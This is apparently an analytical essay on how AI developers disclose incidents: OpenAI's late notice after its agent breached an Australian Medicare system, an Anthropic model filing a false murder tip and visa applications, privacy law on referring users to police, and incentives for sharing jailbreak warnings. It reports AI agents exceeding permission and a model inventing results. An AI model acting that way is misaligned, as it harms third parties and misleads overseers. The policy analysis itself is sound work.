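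ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and, in Fischer and Presta's summary, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

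OpenAI waited at least 29 days to send its notice, which still seems to have been wrong on an important point. This weakens the usual argument for waiting, that an early notice may be wrong. OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). According to A News, OpenAI said at the end of September that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. A security team that trusted the email would have had less reason to change its passwords. An earlier notice, sent in mid-August and listing credentials as "not yet checked", would have been more useful.

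The wait also left the system open to anyone else who found the same way in, though the agent had long since finished its task. Services Australia began securing the system at least 33 days after OpenAI documented the breach.

The email did contain much of what a first notice needs. OpenAI described what the model had done, including creating and reading back a small test file on the server, named an affected page, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it presented the event as a "security vulnerability", which outsiders routinely report to companies and agencies, even though an intruder had already used the vulnerability. The wording may have affected the response. The agency's staff spent their first working day on the message checking whether the vulnerability was real, and their chief information security officer told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

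OpenAI also chose the recipient badly. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, but OpenAI emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better and said that it attracts hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email arrived in the middle of the night in Australia, which was mid-morning in California. Nine days earlier, Altman had been in a room with the deputy prime minister. OpenAI therefore had a better channel, although a conversation between leaders would not have replaced a message to the engineers who could fix the server.

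The Australian government also lost time. Twelve days passed between OpenAI's offer of a briefing and the agency's first request for details, and the tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. OpenAI could have settled that worry with one sentence in its email, and could have phoned on 11 September when nobody had replied. Even so, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

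### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October. On 9 October it published a report on several incidents without naming the systems involved.

In the Philadelphia incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated process. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, which ends by inviting the police to get in touch. The police said the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and stopped the testing process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia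 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police nine days later.

Anthropic took nine days, which was quicker than OpenAI had been but is still hard to justify for this kind of event. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist. The police only needed to know that the tip submitted at a certain minute on a certain page was false and came from a machine. Anthropic could have told them this on the day it found the tip. It may have wanted to check first whether its models had sent other tips to the same department, but it could have told the police that it was still checking.

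Citing transparency, the police announced the incident before Anthropic published its report. Anthropic had already told them when it planned to publish. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic representatives met police officials the day after the notice. The police could therefore question the company within a day, while Services Australia took twelve days to ask OpenAI anything.

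Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that one of the 20 visa applications dates from May and the other 19 from August. Because they arrived through a public form, the State Department had no reason to suspect a machine was involved. It depended on Anthropic to tell it, much as Services Australia depended on OpenAI.

### Three intervals

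The delay in these cases has three parts, and different people control each one. The time from event to detection depends on how closely the developer watches its agents and reviews their logs. The time from detection to notice depends on a decision by the developer's managers and lawyers. The time from notice to action depends mainly on the recipient, although sending the notice to the right place shortens it. Hoefer similarly sees at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case.

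| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 4 days to begin securing the system, 12 to contact OpenAI |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 1 day to a meeting with Anthropic |
| Visa application in May | 130 to 160 days for the first two intervals together | | No action reported |
| Visa applications in August | 38 to 68 days for the first two intervals together | | No action reported |

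The Medicare figures use Australian time. The ranges for the visa applications allow for any day in the month. Aydogan doesn't say when Anthropic found the applications, so the first two intervals can't be separated. The State Department had processed none of the applications, so it may have had little left to do.

In the two cases with known dates, detection took up most of the delay, about two thirds of the time before Australia heard anything and nearly nine tenths before Philadelphia did. Requiring notice on the day of discovery would have saved 29 days in one case and nine in the other.

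Fixing slow detection requires a more thorough search, which is expensive. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behaviour, using about 7,000 dedicated processors, Information Age reports. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide as a result. Monitoring agents while they work would help victims far more than finding traces months later, but only a review of old logs could find the incidents that monitoring had already missed.

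Detecting a breach quickly also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it quickly. If OpenAI had detected the Medicare breach within the hour and sent the same email to the same inbox on a Friday evening, staff might have taken until the following week to confirm it.

### The US government's response

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the Super Intelligence Force gave a statement to the news outlet Axios. According to Aydogan, the task force said that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and that this was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. It named no penalty or means of enforcement.

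The legal basis for the duty is unclear, because a White House task force cannot bind private companies just by announcing a rule. That takes a statute, or an agency with statutory power to make the rule, and seven weeks later Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly imposed the duty. A company might comply anyway, because the government showed in June that it could force a model offline at a few hours' notice. But that pressure works best on companies that expect the government to find out, and in Anthropic's case the government learned of the applications from Anthropic.

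The ten practices in the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October are voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the task force's language. According to the National Law Review's summary, developers should first make every report that the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily share what they know about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. This order partly reconciles the two, but it does not settle whether the October statement counts as a legal requirement.

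The agencies also tell developers to notify the organisations affected, and this advice is more specific than anything in the October statement. A developer should notify every party whose system its agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only used that system to reach another one, as when it passes through a university's server to reach a hospital. The agencies also want developers to give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts of what the agent did. With a transcript, Services Australia's staff could have looked up each command in their own logs instead of spending days establishing whether the weakness existed.

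In voluntary reports to the government, developers should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since this is useful to an agency studying how agents fail. A victim has more use for the name of the affected server. Developers should therefore write two messages and send the victim's first, because it is shorter and more urgent.

None of this works if the evidence has gone. The agencies therefore ask developers to keep, as far as an investigation needs them:

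- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training
- the environment in which the agent worked
- network logs and the agent's rejected actions
- time-stamped logs that resist tampering and are complete enough to reconstruct the agent's steps and reasoning.

The cases from June and July show why it matters how long developers keep logs. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have found neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip, because the reviews came 54 and 72 days later. Keeping everything creates privacy risks, since logs can contain personal data, and the lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile these practices with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident occurs.

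The agencies want people to verify the key facts and a model from a different family to cross-check them. This advice applies to OpenAI, which uses its own models to search its records. According to Antena 3, OpenAI staff also used AI to write parts of the email to Services Australia, although people checked the final version. Nobody has shown that this caused the apparent mistake about credentials. But the recipient may act on any sentence in a first notice, and the notice is short enough for a person to check every sentence against the logs.

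The same lawyers expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. If courts and insurers use them that way, the practices could influence developers more than the task force's "obligation", which gave no details to measure conduct against.

### What the companies had promised

Several developers had published promises to tell governments or the public about dangers before these cases became known, and OpenAI has made new ones since. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected developers' promises to governments and found none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its entry below shows what it promised before then and may be out of date.

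| Company and date | Promise | Trigger | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | It "will notify" a relevant US government entity | A model needs stronger protections than the company's second safety level | Which entity to tell, and when |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It will "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities | The company judges that a model has reached a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Whether such a risk exists, what is relevant, and whether sharing would make AI safer |
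| OpenAI, September 2026 | It intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible" | A model's misaligned behaviour affects a third party | What counts as possible |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | It will notify relevant parties immediately and give regular updates | A breach | Who is relevant |

The two promises from 2025 would not have helped Services Australia or the Philadelphia police. Both concern how capable or dangerous a model is, but an ordinary model can file a false tip, so Anthropic could have fully kept its promise without telling the police anything.

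OpenAI's September promise comes from a framework for reporting misalignment, which it published six days after its email to Australia. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense while a victim's server is still vulnerable. But the victim needs a private message well before publication, and the September promise doesn't cover that. The commitment that Kwon described to the Australian committee in October does, and it is the only one in the table that covers the failure in the Medicare case.

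How far anyone can hold a company to a commitment depends on the verb it uses. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. A company that writes that it "may" notify a government keeps its word whether it notifies or not. "Aim to" is slightly stronger, because a company that made no attempt would break its promise, but an outsider would need its internal records to prove that. If a company writes that it "will" notify within a day, anyone who knows when that period began and when the notice was sent can check whether it did.

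This difference matters legally in California, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator would have a reasonable case against a company that broke a "will notify" commitment in its framework, but a very weak one if the framework said only "aim to". The rule also gives companies a reason to choose the weaker wording, because California does not require them to promise anything to victims or foreign governments. The state probably cannot enforce Kwon's commitment to the Australian committee unless OpenAI writes it into its framework.

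A developer that has promised to notify a government still needs to know whom to call. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had formal incident plans, response leads and staff on call, but its notice in 2026 still went to a public inbox. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had set up points of contact with relevant government agencies and a 24-hour communication protocol for particular kinds of risk. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested this claim. If it is accurate, Z.ai had the kind of government contacts that OpenAI lacked in Canberra, although contacts at home would not have told it whom to call in another country.

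## Handing over data about users who misuse a model

The Philadelphia police could discard a false tip without learning anything about Anthropic's customers. Stopping someone who is misusing a model, however, usually requires knowing who they are. The police need a name or an address to find someone planning an attack, and they can judge the danger better if they see what the person wrote. But people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and a user who describes a massacre may be writing a novel. The developer has to work out whether the law allows it to hand over the data and, if so, whether the danger justifies doing it.

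### The emergency exception in US law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing what their customers write. Section 2702 of the Act makes an exception for emergencies, which allows a provider to give communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone could be killed or seriously hurt and that disclosure cannot wait. The communications must relate to the emergency, so the exception does not automatically cover a user's entire history.

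A provider may disclose in good faith even if it turns out to be wrong about the danger. An older version of the text, preserved in *§ 2702. Disclosure of Contents*, applied only if the provider "reasonably believes" there is "immediate danger". Congress has since replaced reasonable belief with good faith and dropped the word "immediate". A developer can therefore report a threat without knowing the date of the attack, as long as it honestly believes the danger leaves no time to wait.

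The Act treats account records, such as names and email addresses, more leniently than the contents of communications. It also defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body, so foreign police fall outside the emergency exception. On a literal reading, a provider may volunteer the following:

| Recipient | Contents of communications | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, state or local authority | In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | In the same kind of emergency |
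| Foreign police | Only on an order under an agreement with the United States | Yes |
| Rival developer or victim | Only under narrower exceptions, such as the user's consent or the protection of the provider's own property | Yes |

If nobody's life is in danger, these rules let a developer tell a rival the name and email address of a user it has banned, but not volunteer the same record to the FBI unless another exception applies. The rival can search its own customers for that address, although it cannot see the prompts that led to the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the Justice Department's position is that the rules do not bar developers from giving the government aggregate, de-identified data that reveals no contents.

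The rules also make it harder to respond to an emergency abroad. If a US developer finds a user in Canada who is planning a murder, it may send the account records directly to the Canadian police, but probably not the chats. It could send both to the FBI, because the exception covers danger to "any person", and the FBI could pass them on. Going through the FBI adds a step during an emergency, so a developer should know in advance which FBI office will take such a call.

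### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers them. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act protects both prompts and replies. She points out that courts have treated data passing between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though no human is at the other end. Federal agents also cited the Act when they sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have copied a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* summarises a panel of practitioners who agreed that the Act's definitions probably fit many chatbots.

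One of those definitions, in *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records*, covers "computer storage or processing services" provided to the public, which describes a chatbot fairly well. But the ban on disclosure by such services applies only if the provider isn't authorized to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. This part of the ban may therefore not cover a developer whose terms let it train models on customers' chats.

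In December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in Northern California, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI had cited the Act to try to keep a user's chats under seal. Her ruling concerned access to court records, and a better-argued case could turn out differently.

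Even if the Act covers chatbots, it does not prevent a good-faith emergency disclosure to US police, because the exception applies. Whether the Act covers chatbots matters more when a developer wants to send chats to a rival, a victim or foreign police. A cautious developer will probably assume that it does and send only account records.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company disclose personal data on any of several legal grounds, two of which suit an emergency. The company can disclose data to protect someone's vital interests, which includes saving a life, or to pursue a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's own interests. The regulation's preamble counts reporting a possible crime to the competent authority as a legitimate interest. The rules are stricter for health data, which a disturbed user's chats will often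 contain. To disclose health data to save a life, a company must generally show that the user is incapable of consenting, or find another ground, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires some companies to report. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. If it cannot tell which state is concerned, it must inform Europol, the state where it or its legal representative is based, or both.

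It is less clear whether this duty binds chatbot providers. The law defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot that keeps a user's past conversations arguably does that, but a lawyer could reply that the user asked for answers, not storage. If the duty applies, suspicion is enough to trigger it, which is a much lower threshold than OpenAI was using for police referrals in 2025. The duty would not require a company to search for threats, because the same law rules out any general duty to monitor users.

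### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the company moved quickly. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into other organisations' networks. The company concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

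Anthropic began investigating at once. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It also notified industry partners. Anthropic told the public on 13 November, about seven weeks after those ten days ended. The victims' notices therefore did not have to wait for a finished report, whereas Australia's did a year later.

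The report does not date any individual notice, name the authorities or say how many of the 30 targets Anthropic notified. If the company told only the organisations where it had confirmed a break-in, the others lost the chance to check for themselves. Some restraint may be justified, though, because Claude often exaggerated its results during the campaign and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A developer's logs record the model's claims as well as its actions, so passing on every claim would have alarmed organisations that nobody had breached. The developer could still have told them which claims it had not yet checked.

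A developer doesn't need permission under privacy law to ban users, but it might need permission to notify others about them. Espionage seldom puts anyone in danger of death or injury, so the emergency exception would probably not have covered giving the group's prompts to the authorities. Anthropic does not state its legal basis. It may have relied on the exception for protecting its own property, on separate protections for sharing cyber threat data, or on the view that the Act doesn't apply. Victims can also do a lot without seeing any prompts, since a security team can start searching its own logs once it knows the time of an intrusion and the address it came from.

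### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

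About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays anonymous sources from *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI told the newspaper that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company set this threshold itself and could have set it lower without breaching the Stored Communications Act, at least for a report to a US agency, because US law no longer requires the danger to be immediate.

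Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports from her chat history that, after the ban, she continued to discuss building and using firearms with ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found her second account only after the police named her. A ban without a referral can therefore leave the developer knowing less about a user, who moves to an account with no record of earlier warnings, while the police still know nothing.

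The police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI's reviewers had the violent chats but presumably not this history. Neither record proved that she was planning an attack, but together they would have been more worrying than either alone. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, since the police might have visited once more and found no reason to act.

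O'Leary's letter describes several changes, some of which OpenAI had already made:

- Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.
- Reviewers can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence.
- OpenAI will set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds that its automated systems use.

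She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria, which it had adopted "several months" before the letter. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date, according to *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If OpenAI changed the criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have referred this one in time. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that the Canadian government later asked OpenAI to review old cases. Any developer that lowers its threshold should review its old cases without being asked.

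OpenAI gave the second account to the police after finding it, but has resisted requests for data from other Canadian authorities. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for information in February and ordered OpenAI to produce it in September. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general said that the company had also refused to give her government the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The province sued OpenAI in California, and during that lawsuit OpenAI asked Judge Corley to seal the chats.

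OpenAI argued that publishing the ChatGPT conversations could harm the Canadian police investigation. But *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the police took no position and the province opposed sealing. Judge Corley ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly by 8 December, with redactions only for one name and for instructions on making explosives or other weapons. During an emergency, a developer can likewise remove dangerous instructions and share the rest, since the police may need to know that a user asked about explosives, but most other recipients don't need the model's answer.

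### What a lower threshold costs

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so even an accurate system will mostly flag harmless people, though after a shooting it seems obvious that the developer should have called the police. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their children in the bath.

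The figures in this example are illustrative assumptions. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them, or one in a million, reveal a genuine plan for serious violence. An automated classifier flags some users, and human reviewers decide which of those to refer. The reviewers refer 80% of the genuine threats they see and 1% of the other flagged users. With a high threshold, the classifier flags 90% of the genuine threats and 0.1% of other users. A low threshold raises these rates to 99% and 1%.

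| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine threats flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Other users flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Genuine threats referred | 72 | 79 |
| Other users referred | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| False referrals per genuine one | 14 | 126 |

In general, the number of false referrals for each genuine one is (f ÷ t) × (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of users who are genuine threats, t is the share of genuine threats that the company refers, and f is the share of other users that it refers. The formula doesn't include the number of users, so a smaller company with the same error rates would have the same ratio. Because p is so small, the ratio depends heavily on f. If the company skipped human review and referred everyone the classifier flagged, even the high threshold would produce about 1,100 false referrals for each genuine one.

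The low threshold finds seven more genuine threats, but it also sends the police the names of about 9,000 more people who pose none. That is well over 1,000 false referrals for each additional genuine threat. The low threshold also gives reviewers ten times as many cases, and if they hurry, their error rate will rise.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the police do with a referral. If armed officers visit every user, some of whom are in a mental health crisis, 9,000 unnecessary visits could cause deaths. Most referrals might go no further if a trained officer first checks the name against existing records, which could also help the police pick out a user whose firearms they had once removed. A lower threshold is therefore much easier to defend where the police have agreed to a cautious first step.

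The example also understates the value of referrals, because it counts as false every referral of a person who was not planning violence, and some of those people may be suicidal or need other help. In practice, it is also hard to tell which referrals were false, because someone whom a police visit persuaded to abandon a plan may look harmless afterwards. Developers cannot learn whether their thresholds are any good unless the police tell them what happened after each referral.

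OpenAI's new criteria lower the threshold for referring users to the police in one way, because a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing. The expert reviewers may offset some of the extra mistaken referrals. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI refers and how many of those referrals the police consider useful.

### The civil-liberties objection

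Another objection, besides false referrals, is that no judge is involved when a company reads a user's chats and volunteers them to the police. Police normally need a warrant from a judge to read someone's chats. The user may also never find out that the company shared them. Chatbots are more useful when they remember more about their users' lives, which is why Pfefferkorn describes AI companies' records as a potential "treasure trove for law enforcement". People who expect a company to report them may stop confiding in a chatbot, even if it might have directed them to help.

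Human review reduces false referrals but makes the privacy problem worse. Reviewers in the example above spend most of their time reading the chats of people who have done nothing wrong. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let strangers at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

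Pfefferkorn's main safeguard is for companies to insist on a warrant whenever the government asks for user content, which is already OpenAI's stated policy. A company can do this and still volunteer data in an emergency, provided the police cannot treat every request as an emergency. She also wants companies to refuse broad "reverse" warrants, which demand the identity of everyone who typed a particular prompt. Google's experience suggests that such warrants could become common if companies comply. After it began complying with a similar kind, covering everyone whose phone was near a given place, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

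Another proposal would shift some of the judgment from the company to outside experts. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notifies the police, according to CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic. Independent experts would have less reason than the company to refer too many users for fear of lawsuits, or too few for fear of bad publicity. But another group of people would be reading private chats, and the experts would have to be available at night.

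A developer can limit the damage of a mistaken referral by giving the police only the user's name and the few messages that caused concern, and requiring a warrant for the rest. It could also record its reasons for each referral so an auditor can check them later. The Stored Communications Act, according to the text on FindLaw, already provides a modest check of this kind by requiring the US attorney general to report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, including the basis for those where the investigation closed without charges. These reports give a rough measure of unnecessary disclosures, but they leave out disclosures to state and local police.

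Most of these safeguards are still voluntary, as is the decision to refer. Solomon replied that he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out the commitments in O'Leary's letter, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, and CIPPIC argues that the lack of such a plan is a reason for enforceable duties. British Columbia has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026) reports. The courts may act sooner, as the province is also suing OpenAI, claiming it was negligent in not alerting the police. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

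A legal duty to refer users would need to be designed as carefully as a voluntary threshold. If a company faces damages for missing a threat but no penalty for a false referral, its lawyers will advise it to refer almost everyone it flags. A duty to search chats would raise another problem in the United States, where courts can treat a private search as a government search if the government required it. Congress requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. The same approach could work for threats of violence, though it would give a company that fears liability a reason to stop looking.

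## Warning rival developers

A developer that finds a dangerous weakness in its own model may be the only company that knows its competitors have the same one. Telling them raises fewer privacy problems than telling the police about a user, because a description of a jailbreak doesn't have to name anyone. The obstacles are commercial and legal. The company that gives a warning bears the cost while its rival gets most of the benefit, and companies' lawyers worry that conversations between competitors could violate antitrust law.

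### When silence pays

Suppose developers A and B sell similar models, and A discovers a jailbreak that works on both. A fixes its own model within a day, but B doesn't know it has a problem. Assume the following figures:

- If A says nothing, there is a 40% chance that attackers will use the jailbreak on B's model. If A warns B, the chance falls to 10%.
- An attack costs B $50 million, of which $10 million is business that moves to A.
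- An attack costs the victims another $200 million.
- A warning costs A $5 million in reputation, because customers may learn that A's model had the flaw too.

Warning B lowers A's chance of picking up $10 million of B's business by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $3 million. Including the damage to its reputation, the warning costs A $8 million. It saves B $15 million and the victims $60 million on average. A, B and the victims together would be $67 million better off, but A would be worse off, so a company that considers only its own finances will not warn B.

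Shared blame can change A's decision. A has a reason to prevent an attack through B's model if the attack would also cost A money, because customers lose trust in all chatbots or legislators impose new rules on every developer. A should warn B if d × (S − g) > r, where d is how much the warning reduces the chance of an attack, S is what the attack would cost A, g is the business A would gain from it, and r is the cost to A's reputation. With the figures above, S must exceed about $27 million.

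Legislators sometimes respond to one company's failure with rules for all companies. Buie-Moltz (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that members of Congress introduced two bills on powerful AI systems two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One bill would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene in such systems. But the export-control directive of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic's models, so a rival could have had little fear for its own products during that emergency.

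A has another reason to warn B if the companies expect to find more flaws. Suppose B will warn A about future flaws only if A warns B about this one, and each company is equally likely to find each future flaw. A then gains an average of $3.5 million per future flaw, because it is as likely to receive a warning worth $15 million as to give one that costs it $8 million. It recovers the $8 million cost of this warning if it expects at least three more flaws. This works only if neither company knows which flaw will be the last, since neither would have a reason to warn about that one.

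Exchanging warnings also works only between companies of similar ability. If one company finds more than about 65% of the shared flaws, it loses more by giving warnings than it gains by receiving them. The developer with the best researchers therefore has the least to gain from an exchange, although the others most need its warnings.

A neutral go-between can pass A's warning to B without naming A. If this cuts the cost to A's reputation from $5 million to $1 million, warning B costs A $4 million in total.

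| Situation | Cost to A of warning B | Benefit to A | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, no shared blame | $8 million | None | Silence |
| An attack on B also costs A $30 million | $8 million | $9 million | Warn |
| Repeated dealing | $8 million | $3.5 million for each later flaw | Warn if A expects at least three more |
| Go-between, one flaw | $4 million | None | Silence |
| Go-between and repeated dealing | $4 million | $5.5 million for each later flaw | Warn if A expects at least one more |

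A go-between is therefore not enough by itself, but it makes the other reasons for warning much stronger. If the go-between keeps the source anonymous, B cannot return the favor, so the go-between would have to track who contributes and press members that only receive warnings to share their own. Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small group, where researchers can often guess who found what.

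None of these arrangements makes A responsible for the victims' $60 million, by far the largest part of the benefit. That is the main argument for a legal duty to warn, or for liability if a company stays silent. A developer may still warn its rivals because it is the right thing to do, and the arrangements make that cheaper.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the closest thing to such a go-between. Its six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, FMF staff had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. The FMF had already tried something simpler, notifying researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse.

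The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, which are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including who might be behind them and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

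The jailbreak in the example clearly belongs in the first category. Information about a dangerous user is harder to place, because the published definition of a threat concerns attacks on models. A spy who tricks a model into helping with a break-in has arguably manipulated it, but someone who asks ordinary questions about poisons has not, even if a rival developer would want to know that the person has just lost an account elsewhere.

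The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, repairing weaknesses in the company's own systems, strengthening safeguards, training models to close known safety gaps, testing models, preparing incident-response plans, doing safety research and writing internal safety policies. These limits make sharing safer, since a rival may not use a warning to improve its product in other ways.

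But the list contains nothing about passing a warning on to a victim or a government. If Google learned through the FMF that attackers were using a jailbreak against hospitals, it could fix its own model, but it might need the sender's consent before telling the hospitals. The full agreement may cover this. If it doesn't, the members should settle the question before an emergency, perhaps by letting the sender mark a warning as one that can be passed on.

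In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. In May, the FMF said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

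Outsiders can't check these claims. The FMF has not published the text of the agreement. Its updates don't say how many warnings members have shared or when, mention no deadline for sharing, and give no example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it. The agreement is voluntary, and the FMF describes it as enabling members to share, so a company that withheld a jailbreak for a month might not breach it. The FMF also depends on its members for support, so it has a reason to present the results favourably. None of this means the exchange is a failure, since members would soon stop reporting their flaws to a forum that publicised them.

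Leading developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including to tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The six FMF members had the six highest scores across all the commitments. But the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing evidence.

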